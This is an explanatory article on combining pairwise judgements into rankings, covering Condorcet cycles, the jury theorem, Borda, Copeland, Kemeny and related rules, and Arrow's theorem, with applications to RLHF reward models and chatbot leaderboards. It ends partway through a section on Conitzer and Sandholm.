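# Combining noisy pairwise judgements into one ranking: rank aggregation, social choice and human feedback for AI

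## Pairwise judgements, noise and disagreement

Rank aggregation combines many judgements about which of two things is better into a single ranking. The judgements may come from many people, or from one person who answers the same question many times. The task belongs to social choice theory, the mathematical study of how groups reach collective decisions, and elections are the classic case. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, the Frenchmen Nicolas de Condorcet and Jean-Charles de Borda pioneered the field in the eighteenth century, and it grew rapidly in the twentieth with the economist Kenneth Arrow and others. Developers of language models now face the same task when they use human comparisons to train and rank their models.

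### From a table of votes to one order

The input is a set of pairwise comparisons, each a judgement that one of two items is better than the other. Often people supply full rankings instead, each of which contains one comparison for every pair of items. The voters' rankings together are called a profile. Grossi (2021), in *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory*, condenses a profile into a table by counting, for each pair, how many voters rank one item above the other.

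Three of five voters rank A over B over C, and the other two rank B over C over A. Each cell in the table below gives the number of voters who prefer the row's item to the column's item.

| | over A | over B | over C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | – | 3 | 3 |
| **B** | 2 | – | 5 |
| **C** | 2 | 0 | – |

So A beats B by 3–2, A beats C by 3–2, and B beats C by 5–0.

A rule has to choose one order from the six possible for three items, or from more than 3.6 million for ten. A rule that uses only the table lacks some information, because the table does not record who cast which vote. Suppose one voter ranks A over B over C and another ranks them in reverse. Every pair ties 1–1, and both voters rank B in the middle. If the two rankings are instead B over A over C and its reverse, every pair still ties 1–1, but both voters rank A in the middle.

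The simplest thing to do with the table is to ask who wins each contest. The majority relation places one item above another whenever more voters prefer it than prefer the other. In the example it places A above B, A above C and B above C, which happens to be a complete ranking. An item that beats every other item head to head is a Condorcet winner, and here that is A. (Some writers, including the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, also count an item that only ties some of its contests.)

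The Kendall tau distance between two rankings is the number of pairs that they put in opposite order. The two rankings in the example order A and B differently, and also A and C, but both put B above C, so their distance is 2. Grossi calls this the "swap distance", because it is also the smallest number of swaps between neighbours that turns one ranking into the other. In the example, swapping A with B and then A with C turns A, B, C into B, C, A. With three items, the largest possible distance is 3, which is the distance between a ranking and its reverse.

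A Condorcet winner need not exist. Let three voters rank the items as follows:

| Voter | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

Voters 1 and 3 prefer A to B, voters 1 and 2 prefer B to C, and voters 2 and 3 prefer C to A. Each voter's ranking is coherent, but combining them by majority produces a loop, called a Condorcet cycle. Whichever item is ranked first, two of the three voters prefer the same other item.

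How often cycles occur depends on how the rankings vary. If every possible profile is equally likely, cycles become more common as the numbers of voters and items grow, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites work in which even small systematic departures from that assumption make them much rarer. The economist Duncan Black found that cycles cannot occur if the items can be arranged along a line, as tax rates can, so that each voter has a favourite point and likes items less the further they lie from it in either direction. The five voters above meet this condition with the items in the order A, B, C. No order works for the three voters in the cycle, because each item is somebody's last choice, and under this condition the middle item cannot be anyone's last choice.

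### Error or difference

Suppose the five voters are doctors ranking treatments A, B and C by how many patients each saves. There is a true order, and at least two of the doctors have part of it wrong. If the voters are instead five friends choosing a restaurant, they could cast the same votes without anyone being mistaken.

*Objective Social Choice* (2020) calls work "objective" if it treats votes as noisy reflections of an underlying truth, and "subjective" if it takes the more usual approach of judging the group's ranking by its members' preferences. This section uses the plainer terms "noise" and "disagreement". The noise interpretation goes back to Condorcet's 1785 essay. According to *Designing Rules to Pick a Rule* (2025), he assumed that each voter had a fixed probability of ranking any pair correctly, and solved the resulting problem for two and three items.

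If the judges' disagreement is noise, the 3–2 vote for A over B is weak evidence that A is better. Suppose each judge is right about any pair 60% of the time, independently of the others, and that either order was equally likely before the vote. If A is better, three judges were right and two were wrong, and the probability of their particular votes is 0.6³ × 0.4². If B is better, the probability of the same votes is 0.6² × 0.4³. The first figure is 1.5 times the second, so the chance that A is better is 60%. A single judge's vote for A would give the same chance, because the other four votes cancel out. The 5–0 vote for B over C favours B by a factor of 1.5⁵, or about 7.6 to 1, which makes the chance that B is better roughly 88%. On this reading, the table has two shaky results and one fairly solid one, and the obvious remedy is to ask more judges about A.

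On the disagreement reading, 3–2 simply means that three people want A above B and two don't. If the five are the whole group, more votes would add nothing, and if they are a sample, more votes would only measure the population's split more exactly. The open question is what the group owes to the two who put A last. One argument for siding with the three is that majority rule leaves the fewest people on the losing side. This argument doesn't require a true answer, but it does assume that everyone has the same amount at stake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a result by Harry Brighouse and Marc Fleurbaey that, when stakes differ, the rule that maximises total benefit weights each vote in proportion to the voter's stake. If the two minority voters care twice as much about A against B as the three do, their votes weigh 4 against 3 and B should come first. Weighting by stake would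 be strange for the doctors, because a doctor's vote should weigh more if she is more often right, however little she cares about the result.

With only two items, both readings lead to majority rule, provided that voters are equally accurate or have equal stakes. Majority rule picks the answer most likely to be true, and in 1952 Kenneth May proved that it is also the only rule that treats all voters alike, treats both items alike and lets any gain in support break a tie. With three or more items, the two readings can lead to different rules. On the noise reading, the rule follows from a model of how voters make errors. This method, called maximum likelihood, picks the true order under which the observed votes are most probable. Grossi shows that Condorcet's error model leads to the ranking with the smallest total Kendall tau distance to the votes. He also shows that a different error model,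 in which a voter's probability of putting the truly best item in a given place halves with each place down the ranking, leads to Borda's method of awarding points for each place.

In *Common Voting Rules as Maximum Likelihood Estimators*, Conitzer and Sandholm (2012) asked which common voting rules are the best guess under some noise model. If votes are independent given the truth, only some of them are. Without that restriction every rule qualifies, so a maximum-likelihood defence of a rule is convincing only if its noise model is believable. If votes differ because people really disagree, there is no hidden order to estimate, and people compare rules by the properties they want a fair procedure to have. Specialists have not agreed on a best rule this way either, as *Designing Rules to Pick a Rule* notes.

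The table doesn't show which reading applies, because a 3–2 split looks the same whether two people made a mistake or want something different. Asking the same voters again helps a little. If they keep changing their answers, some of the conflict is noise. A consistent answer is harder to interpret, because a person can be consistently wrong. Mostly one has to decide from the subject matter whether the question has a correct answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) sorts the possible grounds of correctness into logical, empirical and normative facts, and allows that judgements of taste may have none. Some questions are ambiguous. Voters in a presidential election may be judging who would best serve the public good or who would best satisfy the citizens' preferences, and an answer can be correct for one and wrong for the other.

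### What voting does to independent error

Where there is a right answer, voting can be remarkably good at finding it. Condorcet's jury theorem concerns a choice between two options, one of them correct. Each of n judges, with n odd, is right with the same probability p, which exceeds one half, and the judges err independently. The majority is right whenever at least (n + 1)/2 of them are, so its probability of being right is

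P(n) = Σ C(n, h) · pʰ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʰ,

where h runs from (n + 1)/2 to n and C(n, h) is the number of ways to pick h judges out of n. The theorem states that P(n) rises with every pair of judges added and approaches 1 as the panel grows. With judges who are right 60% of the time, a panel of 3 is right about 65% of the time, a panel of 11 about 75%, and a panel of 101 about 98%.

Grossi's proof shows why. Two extra judges can change the verdict only if the existing panel split by a single vote. They correct a wrong verdict if both vote right, and overturn a right verdict if both vote wrong. The ratio of the first probability to the second is p to 1 − p, so the extra judges help on balance when p is above one half. The benefit shrinks as the panel grows because one-vote splits become rarer. When p is below one half, extra judges make the majority less accurate, and 101 judges who are each right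 40% of the time produce a correct majority only about 2% of the time.

The independence condition is demanding because it requires that learning one judge was right does not change the probability that another was. Secret ballots and separate rooms do not guarantee this, since people who never meet can still go wrong for the same reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists shared evidence, shared concepts and methods, and shared conditions such as noise or heat as possible reasons. Annotators who compare two chatbot answers all read the same texts, so a fluent mistake in one of them can mislead them all.

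To illustrate the damage, suppose the evidence the judges see is helpful in three cases out of four, and each judge is then right 70% of the time. In the remaining quarter of cases the evidence is misleading, and each judge is right only 30% of the time. Within each kind of case the judges err independently. Over all cases, each judge is still right 60% of the time, as before.

| Judges | Majority right, independent errors | Majority right, shared evidence |
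|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 3 | 65% | 64% |
| 11 | 75% | 71% |
| 101 | 98% | 75% |

Small panels lose little accuracy. The accuracy of large panels levels off at 75%, because in the misleading quarter of cases a bigger panel is more likely to be wrong. This is an instance of a theorem by Franz Dietrich and Kai Spiekermann, in which a group's accuracy tends, as the group grows, to the probability that the shared circumstances favour the truth, plus half the probability that they favour neither side.

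Condorcet's theorem requires judges to err independently and to be right more often than a coin toss. If we look only at cases with the same evidence, the remaining errors could well be independent, but the judges must then be better than a coin toss in every kind of case, and they are not when the evidence is misleading. Dietrich has argued that the two conditions are therefore almost never justified together. The original theorem is better evidence that some voting helps than that a great deal of voting makes a group infallible.

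With three or more items, Condorcet's model also assumes that one judge's answers about different pairs are independent of each other, so a judge may prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. At 60% accuracy, 24% of judges would give cyclic answers like these. A ranking cannot contain such a cycle, and Grossi points out that independence across pairs is incompatible with assuming coherent individual rankings. He follows the economist Peyton Young in dropping the assumption of coherent rankings.

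### Two uses in AI

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on comparisons. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual steps. Annotators see a prompt with two responses and pick the better one. Developers then fit a reward model, which gives each response to a prompt a numerical score. They usually use the Bradley–Terry model, which converts the difference between two scores into the probability that one response beats the other. Finally, they adjust the language model's policy, the probabilities with which it gives each possible response, so that it earns high scores while staying close to the original model. This procedure treats annotators as interchangeable and their disagreements as noise around a common truth. Halpern and colleagues acknowledge that it has worked well on tasks where evaluators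 largely agree. Where evaluators disagree, fitting the scores also determines whose preferences prevail.

Public leaderboards use votes to rank language models. A visitor typically types in a question, reads two answers without knowing which models wrote them, and votes for the better one. The operator pools the votes of many visitors and publishes a single ranking. Each visitor judges only a few of the possible pairs. Visitors also choose the questions, so a vote reflects what the visitor asked as well as their taste and mistakes.

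## Borda, Copeland and the limits set by Arrow's theorem

Borda's rule and Copeland's rule can choose different winners from the same rankings. Suppose three voters rank A over B over C, and two rank B over C over A. Borda's rule counts the pairwise votes each candidate receives, so B wins with seven to A's six. Copeland's rule counts the pairwise contests each candidate wins, so A wins because it beats both B and C by three votes to two.

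### Votes or contests

An item's Borda score is the number of pairwise votes it wins. A gets 3 votes against B and 3 against C, B gets 2 against A and 5 against C, and C gets 2 against A and none against B. The totals are 7 for B, 6 for A and 2 for C, so the Borda ranking is B, A, C. The totals are the same if each voter gives an item one point for every item she ranks below it.

An item's Copeland score is the number of head-to-head majority contests it wins. A wins two, B wins one and C wins none, so Copeland's ranking is A, B, C.

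The difference comes from B's 5–0 win over C. Borda counts all five votes for B, while Copeland counts one win, the same as for each of A's 3–2 wins. *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* (2026) calls Copeland "majoritarian" and Borda "compromise-based", and the labels fit this case. Three of the five voters prefer A to B, but the other two put A last, and nobody puts B last.

Deleting C, the item that came last, changes the Borda winner from B to A. A now has 3 points and B has 2, even though nobody has changed their mind about A and B. Copeland puts A ahead of B with or without C.

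B and C are next to each other on every ballot, as two nearly identical products might be. Voting theorists call such items clones. Adding C gives B an extra point from every voter, because they all prefer B to C, but gives A an extra point only from the three voters who rank A above C. B's supporters could therefore help B by nominating a slightly worse copy of it.

The two minority voters could also be lying. Suppose they really rank B over A over C. Borda's totals are then A 8, B 7 and C 0, and A wins. If the two pretend to rank A last, A drops to 6 and B wins with 7. The same lie doesn't change the winner under Copeland's rule, because A still beats both rivals by 3–2. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014), Borda replied to this objection that he meant his scheme for honest people. But Copeland's rule isn't immune in general. Allan Gibbard and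 Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that under any non-random rule for picking one winner from three or more possible winners, voters can sometimes gain by lying, unless the rule is a dictatorship.

### What to do with a cycle

Copeland's rule has more trouble with cycles. Take the five voters and add two copies of the three-voter cycle from the previous section, which makes eleven voters in all:

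| Voters | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | A | B | C |
| 4 | B | C | A |
| 2 | C | A | B |

A beats B 7–4, B beats C 9–2, and C beats A 6–5. Each item wins one contest, so Copeland's rule gives a three-way tie.

Ranked pairs, which Nicolaus Tideman published in 1987, uses the size of each majority to break the cycle. It takes the contests from the most lopsided to the closest and accepts each result unless it would complete a cycle with those already accepted. Here it accepts B over C (9–2), then A over B (7–4), and skips C over A (6–5). The ranking is A, B, C.

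Schulze's rule compares chains of majorities, and a chain is only as strong as its narrowest link. A beats B with 7 votes and B beats C with 9, so the chain from A to C has strength 7. C beats A directly, but with only 6 votes, so A goes above C. The same comparison for the other pairs again gives A, B, C. With three items in a cycle of unequal majorities, both rules simply discard the narrowest one, but with more items they can disagree. (A maximal lottery takes another way out and chooses at random among the items in the cycle, with suitable odds.)

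Copeland, ranked pairs and Schulze are all Condorcet-consistent: they put a Condorcet winner first whenever there is one. But under these rules too, the position of a third item can change the order of two others. Suppose the four voters who rank B over C over A move B from first place to last. No voter has changed their order of A and C. C now beats both A and B by 6–5, so all three rules put C first. Before the change, ranked pairs and Schulze had A above C, and Copeland had them tied.

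### Arrow's theorem

In 1951 Kenneth Arrow showed that no cleverer rule would avoid the problem entirely. His theorem concerns rules that turn a profile into a ranking of all the items, possibly with ties but never with a cycle. If there are at least three items and finitely many voters, no such rule meets all four of these conditions:

- **Every profile allowed:** the rule gives a ranking whatever the voters' rankings are.
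- **Unanimity:** if every voter prefers one item to another, so does the group's ranking.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives:** if every voter orders two items the same way in one profile as in another, the group orders those two items the same way in both.
- **No dictator:** there is no voter whose strict preference between any two items always becomes the group's preference.

Independence compares two profiles over the same list of items, whereas deleting C changes the list. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Arrow himself blurred the distinction when he illustrated his condition with a candidate who dies after the poll. Borda's rule violates independence and can also reorder the remaining items when one is deleted. When the two minority voters lowered A beneath C, the winner changed even though no voter changed their order of A and B.

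*Three brief proofs of Arrow's Impossibility Theorem* (Geanakoplos, 2005) gives a proof short enough to follow here. It shows that any rule that allows every profile and respects unanimity and independence has a dictator.

Suppose every voter ranks B either first or last. The group must then rank B first or last too, even if the voters are evenly split. Otherwise there would be two other items, A and C, with the group ranking A at least as high as B and B at least as high as C. Now suppose every voter moves C above A. Since B is at one end of each ballot, they can do this without changing how they compare B with anything. By independence, the group still ranks A at least as high as B and B at least as high as C, and so A at least as high as C. But every voter now prefers C to A, so by unanimity the group must rank C above A, which is a contradiction.

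Next, suppose every voter ranks B last, so the group does too. The voters then move B from last place to first, one at a time. Once all have done so, the group must rank B first. Since the group can never rank B in the middle, B jumps from bottom to top when one particular voter, whom we call the pivot, moves it.

The pivot dictates the order of A and C. Suppose she ranks A over B over C, while those before her keep B first, those after her keep B last, and all of them order A and C in any way. Every voter compares A with B as they did just before the jump, when the group ranked B last, so the group ranks A above B. Every voter compares B with C as they did just after the jump, when the group ranked B first, so the group ranks B above C. The group therefore ranks A above C, however the other voters order them. By independence, moving B on the ballots can't change the group's order of A and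 C, so that order matches the pivot's in every profile.

If we repeat the argument with C as the moving item, we find a voter who dictates the order of A and B. That voter must be the pivot, because the pivot alone changed the group's order of A and B when she moved B. By the same reasoning, she also dictates the order of B and C.

Grossi proves that there is a dictator by narrowing decisive coalitions down to a single voter. A coalition is decisive for a pair if its members settle the order of that pair whenever they agree. Unanimity and independence imply that a coalition decisive for one pair is decisive for all, and that the decisive coalitions form an ultrafilter. With finitely many voters, an ultrafilter always includes a coalition with only one member, who is the dictator.

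The theorem makes no reference to elections, and the voters could just as well be annotators comparing a chatbot's answers. Every rule has to give something up:

| Rule | Ranking, five voters | Ranking, eleven voters | Condition it gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority relation | A, B, C | none (cycle) | every profile allowed |
| Borda | B, A, C | B, A, C | independence |
| Copeland | A, B, C | three-way tie | independence |
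| Ranked pairs | A, B, C | A, B, C | independence |
| Schulze | A, B, C | A, B, C | independence |

Most rules in use give up independence, including plurality voting, which counts only first places, and Kemeny's rule, which chooses the ranking with the fewest disagreements with the voters. The theorem guarantees that such a rule violates independence on some pair of profiles, but it doesn't establish how often those profiles occur.

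Voters could also give more information than a ranking by grading every item on a fixed scale from excellent to poor, with the items then ranked by their median grade. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that, with an odd number of voters, this method meets all of Arrow's conditions once those conditions are restated in terms of grades. But "good" has to mean much the same to everyone. If people's thresholds for each grade can differ widely, grades carry no more information than rankings, and a result close to Arrow's theorem applies. Amartya Sen similarly found that numerical utilities do not avoid the impossibility unless one person's can be compared with another's.

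### Does independence ask too much?

Economists and philosophers have disputed independence more than any of Arrow's other conditions. Its defenders usually argue that it prevents spoilers. Maskin (2024), in *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition*, illustrates this with a stylised version of the 2016 Republican primary. Suppose 40% of voters rank Trump over Kasich over Rubio, 35% rank Kasich over Trump over Rubio, and 25% rank Rubio over Kasich over Trump. Trump wins under plurality voting, although 60% prefer Kasich to him, because Rubio takes first-place votes that would otherwise go to Kasich.

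Maskin wants to exclude such cases, but he thinks that independence also stops a rule from sensibly using a voter's full ranking as evidence of how strongly she prefers one item to another. Suppose we choose a rule before knowing what the items will be, so that a voter's utilities are equally likely to belong to the items in any order. If her utilities are 10, 6 and 1, the gap between A and B is 9 when C lies between them in her ranking, 5 when C lies above both, and 4 when C lies below both. Whatever the three numbers are, the gap between two items is larger on average when the third lies between them.

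Maskin's modified independence therefore lets the group's order of two items depend on how each voter orders them and on how many other items she puts between them. If both are the same for every voter in two profiles, the group must order the pair the same way in both. He proves that Borda's rule is the only one that satisfies this condition together with the following:

- The rule accepts every profile and treats all voters alike and all items alike.
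- If A overtakes B on some ballots, this never hurts A against B, and it breaks a tie between them in A's favour.
- If separate groups of voters all produce the same strict ranking, its top item stays on top when the groups merge.
- The group's verdict doesn't jump at the boundary between profiles that favour A and profiles that favour B (continuity).

Almost every familiar rule passes these other tests, so modified independence is what separates Borda's from the rest.

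A small case shows where the Borda points come from. Suppose voters can hold only the three rankings in a Condorcet cycle: A, B, C; C, A, B; and B, C, A. The first two place A directly above B, and the last places B two steps above A. If a third of the voters hold each ranking, the items must tie by symmetry. Under modified independence, the order of A and B depends only on the share of voters who put A directly above B, so the two tie whenever that share is two thirds. A leads if the share is higher, and B leads if it is lower. Borda's rule has the same threshold, since one voter who puts B two steps above A offsets two voters who put A one step above B. Among the original five voters, 60% put A directly above B, which is less than two thirds, so B comes first.

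Maskin's proof treats the electorate as a continuum and leaves open the case of finitely many voters. Barokas and Nitzan (2025), in *Borda rule and arrow's independence condition in finite societies*, extend the result to that case by adding an axiom that small changes in voters' preferences should not affect the outcome too much. Less seems to be needed with more than three candidates. *Good election rules with more than three candidates are Borda* (2024) proves that, for finitely many voters whom the rule treats alike, only Borda's rule satisfies modified independence and unanimity. For three candidates, Gendler (2024), in *Non-Borda elections under relaxed IIA conditions*, constructs rules that satisfy modified independence and other sensible conditions but are far from Borda's. Maskin cites a rule of Gendler's that meets every condition of his theorem except the one about merging groups,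 so the theorem needs that condition even though it looks mild.

The inference about strength of preference is more vulnerable. It is sound for someone who knows nothing about the items, but it can be badly wrong for someone who knows what they are. Two of the five voters place C between B and A, and Borda's rule counts this as evidence that they strongly prefer B to A. If C is nearly identical to B, its position is almost no evidence of how strong that preference is. Maskin would reply that a society picks its rule before it knows the candidates, which is reasonable as long as nobody can add candidates with the rule in mind.

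Maskin's claim to have excluded spoilers also depends on a narrow definition. He counts an item as a spoiler only if moving it from the bottom of every ballot to the top of some reverses the order of two others. In the five-voter example, C changes the winner by moving from the bottom to the middle of two ballots, so it doesn't count, though A's supporters would surely call it a spoiler. Copeland, ranked pairs and Schulze also exclude spoilers in this sense, because an item that every voter puts first or last gets the same result against all its rivals and so can't be part of a cycle.

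### The case for Condorcet-consistent rules

If the five voters adopt Borda's choice, B, three of them would rather have A. A Condorcet-consistent rule avoids this when there is a Condorcet winner, because it chooses that candidate and no majority prefers another. Maskin himself contributed to this side of the argument with *Strategy-Proofness, Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives, and Majority Rule*, written with Dasgupta. The paper requires unanimity, equal treatment of voters and of candidates, full independence of irrelevant alternatives, a decisive result and resistance to strategic voting. No rule can meet all these requirements for every profile, but majority rule meets them whenever the possible preferences are limited enough for some rule to do so, and it is the only rule with this property.

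Arrow's independence condition can also be weakened in a way that does not favour Borda's rule. *Axioms for Defeat in Democratic Elections* (Holliday and Pacuit, 2020) proposes Coherent IIA, which, roughly, lets other candidates overturn one candidate's defeat of another only by making the majorities more cyclic. Together with five widely satisfied axioms, this condition singles out Split Cycle, a method of deciding who defeats whom that discards the narrowest majority in each cycle. So the need to weaken Arrow's condition is not in itself an argument for Borda's rule. The choice depends largely on whether one would rather admit evidence about strength of preference or make an exception for cycles.

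Holliday has also proposed a simpler rule for elections with four finalists, which elects the candidate with the most head-to-head wins and breaks ties by the smallest loss. In the example with eleven voters, every item has one win, so the rule picks A, whose loss by a single vote is the smallest. *Axiomatizations of a simple Condorcet voting method* (2025) derives this rule from a set of axioms and extends it to five candidates, but does not settle the case of six or more. Ranked pairs and Schulze have an advantage over Borda and Copeland because, under these two rules, adding a clone of one item can't change whether another item wins.

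Borda's defenders have good examples too. Suppose six voters join the earlier five, two with each of the rankings A, C, B; C, B, A; and B, A, C. Each item is first, second and last equally often among the newcomers, so their rankings arguably cancel out. Under Borda's rule they do, because every total rises by 6 and the order stays the same. But the vote between A and B changes from 3–2 for A to 6–5 for B, and B becomes the Condorcet winner. Donald Saari relied heavily on such cases to defend Borda's rule, while Mathias Risse argued for Copeland's. A majoritarian can answer that four of the six newcomers prefer B to A, and that there is no reason to ignore them.

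Peyton Young proposed a related condition, that an item that wins in each of several groups should also win when the groups vote together. Maskin cites Young's proof that, among rules that treat all voters equally and all items equally, only those that award fixed points for each place on the ballot meet this condition. No such rule always elects the Condorcet winner when one exists.

Part of this dispute depends on whether the votes differ because of noise or disagreement. If the five are doctors judging the same facts, B's 5–0 win over C and A's narrower 3–2 win are some evidence that B is better than A. Full independence would require ignoring that evidence. Whether it is strong enough to overturn the direct 3–2 vote depends on the error model. If the five are friends who want different things, how B fares against C has much less bearing on what they owe each other when choosing between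 A and B. The case for independence is strongest here, though a friend who ranks A last may still be entitled to some extra consideration.

### Preferences along a single line

Arrow's theorem assumes that a rule must handle every possible profile. If some profiles never arise, the majority relation may be enough. Preferences are single-peaked if the items can be placed on a shared line so that each voter has one favourite and likes items less the further they lie from it in either direction. In 1948 Duncan Black proved that when preferences are single-peaked and the number of voters is odd, pairwise majorities always form a ranking. The top item is the favourite of the median voter, with voters ordered by where their favourites lie on the line.

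The median voter's favourite beats any item to its left. The median voter prefers it, as does everyone whose favourite lies at the same point or further right, and together they form a majority. The same argument, with the directions reversed, applies to items on its right. Three of the five voters favour A and two favour B, so the median voter favours A, which is the Condorcet winner.

With an even number of voters, ties can prevent majority comparisons from forming a consistent ranking. Suppose one voter ranks C over A over B and another ranks B over C over A. Their preferences are single-peaked along the line B, C, A. A ties with B, and B ties with C, but both voters prefer C to A. Hervé Moulin avoided this problem by adding a "phantom" voter with a fixed single-peaked ranking, which makes the number of voters odd.

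Borda's rule gains much less from the restriction. With the five voters, it still ranks B first and still switches to A when C is removed. *Arrow's single peaked domains, richness, and domains for plurality* (2024) looked for sets of rankings on which Borda's rule satisfies independence, under both Arrow's version of independence and John Nash's. The sets differ between the two versions, but in each case they are small and leave few possible winners.

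How often real preferences lie along one line is an empirical question. They plausibly do when everyone judges the options by one shared feature, such as cost or temperature, even if people disagree about how much of it is best. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites 2013 work by Christian List and colleagues, who found that discussion among voters sometimes brings their preferences closer to this pattern.

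## Kemeny's rule: the order with the fewest disagreements

In 1959 the mathematician John Kemeny proposed that a group should adopt the ranking with the fewest disagreements, that is, the smallest total Kendall tau distance to its members' rankings. Three voters who rank A over B over C and two who rank B over C over A make fifteen pairwise judgements between them. The six possible orders disagree with these judgements as follows:

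| Order | On A and B | On A and C | On B and C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| B, A, C | 3 | 2 | 0 | 5 |
| B, C, A | 3 | 3 | 0 | 6 |
| A, C, B | 2 | 2 | 5 | 9 |
| C, A, B | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
| C, B, A | 3 | 3 | 5 | 11 |

Kemeny's rule picks A, B, C. Borda's order, B, A, C, comes second with one more disagreement.

In a Kemeny ranking, no item loses its head-to-head contest with the item directly below it. If one did, swapping the two would reduce the disagreements on that pair without changing the order of any other pair. A Condorcet winner therefore always comes first, because in any lower position it would beat the item directly above it.

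If the majorities form a cycle, the order chosen by Kemeny's rule must contradict at least one of them. For the previous section's eleven voters, the order A, B, C contradicts only C's 6–5 win over A and has 12 disagreements. The order B, C, A has 14, and C, A, B has 18. Ranked pairs and Schulze's rule also choose A, B, C. With more items the rules can differ, because Kemeny's rule will contradict one large majority if that avoids contradicting enough smaller ones, and ranked pairs never does this.

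Disagreements add up when groups merge, so if two groups have the same Kemeny ranking, that ranking is also best for the two together. In 1978 Peyton Young and Arthur Levenglick proved that Kemeny's is the only rule with this property that also treats all items alike and meets a version of Condorcet's criterion. The property holds for whole rankings but not for winners. In the previous section's example, the original five voters have the Kemeny ranking A, B, C, and A ties for first among the six newcomers, but the Kemeny ranking for all eleven is B, A, C.

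### The most probable order

Young (1988), in *Condorcet's Theory of Voting*, gave the rule a statistical justification. Let p, which is above one half, be the probability that a voter judges any given pair correctly in Condorcet's error model. Suppose the voters make N judgements, and d of them disagree with some candidate for the true order. If that candidate is the truth, the probability of the votes is

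p^(N−d) · (1 − p)^d = p^N · ((1 − p)/p)^d.

The factor p^N is the same for every order, and each disagreement multiplies the likelihood by (1 − p)/p. This is less than 1 when p is above one half, so the order with the fewest disagreements is the most likely. For example, B, A, C has one more disagreement than A, B, C, so A, B, C is 1.5 times as likely if voters are right 60% of the time and three times as likely if they are right 75% of the time. The winning order is the same for every p above one half, so we can find it without knowing how accurate the voters are.

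The Mallows model rules out cyclic answers from a single voter by assigning probabilities to whole rankings. Write φ for (1 − p)/p. A voter reports a ranking at Kendall tau distance d from the truth with probability φ^d / Z, where Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. Elkind and Shah's *Electing the Most Probable Without Eliminating the Irrational* describes an equivalent procedure in which the voter judges each pair independently and starts again if the answers contain a cycle. With three items and p = 0.6, the voter reports the true order 28% of the time and its exact reverse 8% of the time. Kemeny's ranking is still the most likely one because Z doesn't depend on which order is true.

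Throwing away cycles leaves voters' accuracy on neighbouring items at 60% but raises it to 66% on the first and last items. It makes sense that items further apart are easier to order, though the effect is weak. Elkind and Shah call the model somewhat unrealistic and attribute its popularity partly to the convenience of a single noise parameter.

The five votes also give some reason to doubt it. The voters are unanimous about B and C but barely agree about A and B, so some pairs may be easier to judge than others. With only five voters this could be luck, since a 5–0 vote between neighbours happens about 8% of the time at p = 0.6. If fifty voters split 50–0 on B and C, luck would no longer be a plausible explanation.

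### The likeliest best item

Suppose the five voters are doctors who need to choose one treatment, and the order of the other two doesn't matter. Young's paper points out that the top treatment in the most probable order isn't always the best choice, and that Borda's rule sometimes gives a better estimate of which one is best.

To find the probability that A is best, add up the probabilities of the two orders that put A first. If all six orders were equally likely before the vote, the chances of A, B and C are in the proportions

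φ⁴ + φ⁹ for A, φ⁵ + φ⁶ for B, and φ¹⁰ + φ¹¹ for C.

| Accuracy p | A, B, C is the true order | A is best | B is best | C is best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 29.4% | 40.2% | 43.8% | 16.0% |
| 0.60 | 41.9% | 47.4% | 46.5% | 6.1% |
| 0.70 | 61.1% | 62.0% | 37.4% | 0.5% |

A and B are equally likely to be the best item when φ + φ³ = 1, which is at p ≈ 0.594. Below that, when the doctors are less reliable, B is more likely to be best, even though A heads the most probable order. This is because B heads the second and third most probable orders, which together are more probable than the two orders headed by A. One of A's two orders, A, C, B, contradicts a unanimous vote.

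The best item has to be better than both of the others. At p = 0.6, the votes taken pair by pair give A a 60% chance of being better than B and a 60% chance of being better than C, for a product of 36%. B has a 40% chance against A and an 88% chance against C, for a product of 35%. As p falls from 0.6 towards one half, A's product, which comes from two narrow wins, falls more than B's, which includes a unanimous win.

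When p is very close to one half, φ^d is roughly 1 − d(1 − φ), so the item most likely to be best is the one whose orders have the fewest disagreements in total. The totals are 5 + 6 = 11 for B, 4 + 9 = 13 for A and 10 + 11 = 21 for C. Each total is twice the number of votes against the item, plus 5. For example, both orders that start with B contradict the 3 votes against B, and because they rank A and C in opposite ways, exactly one of them contradicts each of the 5 voters on that pair. The item with the lowest total is therefore the one with the fewest votes against it, which is the Borda winner. When p is close to 1, the order with the fewest disagreements is far more likely than the others, so the Kemeny winner is the item most likely to be best.

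Ariel Procaccia and colleagues proved both limits for any number of items, according to Elkind and Shah. Elkind and Shah also found that Young seems to have mistakenly allowed the true comparisons to contain cycles. This can change the answer when there are four or more items, but not when there are three, because once one item is on top the other two can't form a cycle.

Borda's advantage also shrinks as the panel grows. Copying a profile k times moves the crossing point from φ to its k-th root. With fifty voters in the same proportions as the original five, B is more likely than A to be the best item only if p is below about 0.51, and with five hundred, only if p is below about 0.501. So Borda's rule is the better guide to the best item when the panel is small or its members are barely more accurate than chance. The five doctors are a borderline case. Eleven of their fifteen judgements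 agree with the order A, B, C, which would suggest an accuracy of about 73% and favour A, but fifteen judgements are too few to be sure.

Even someone who wants a full ranking may do better with an order other than Kemeny's. Kemeny's order is the most likely to be exactly right, but at p = 0.55 that probability is only 29%. At that accuracy, B is above A in the true order with probability 51%, so B, A, C has the fewest expected mistakes and is the better choice for someone who would accept a nearly correct ranking.

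All of this assumes that the votes differ because of noise. If the five voters are friends with different tastes, these probabilities have no meaning, and we have to defend Kemeny's rule as a compromise. It still minimizes total disagreement, but most of that disagreement can fall on two of the five.

### Which other rules are best guesses

Kemeny's rule gives the best guess of the true order under one particular noise model. When Conitzer and Sandholm looked for noise models that would justify other rules, they required votes to be independent and identically distributed given the true order.

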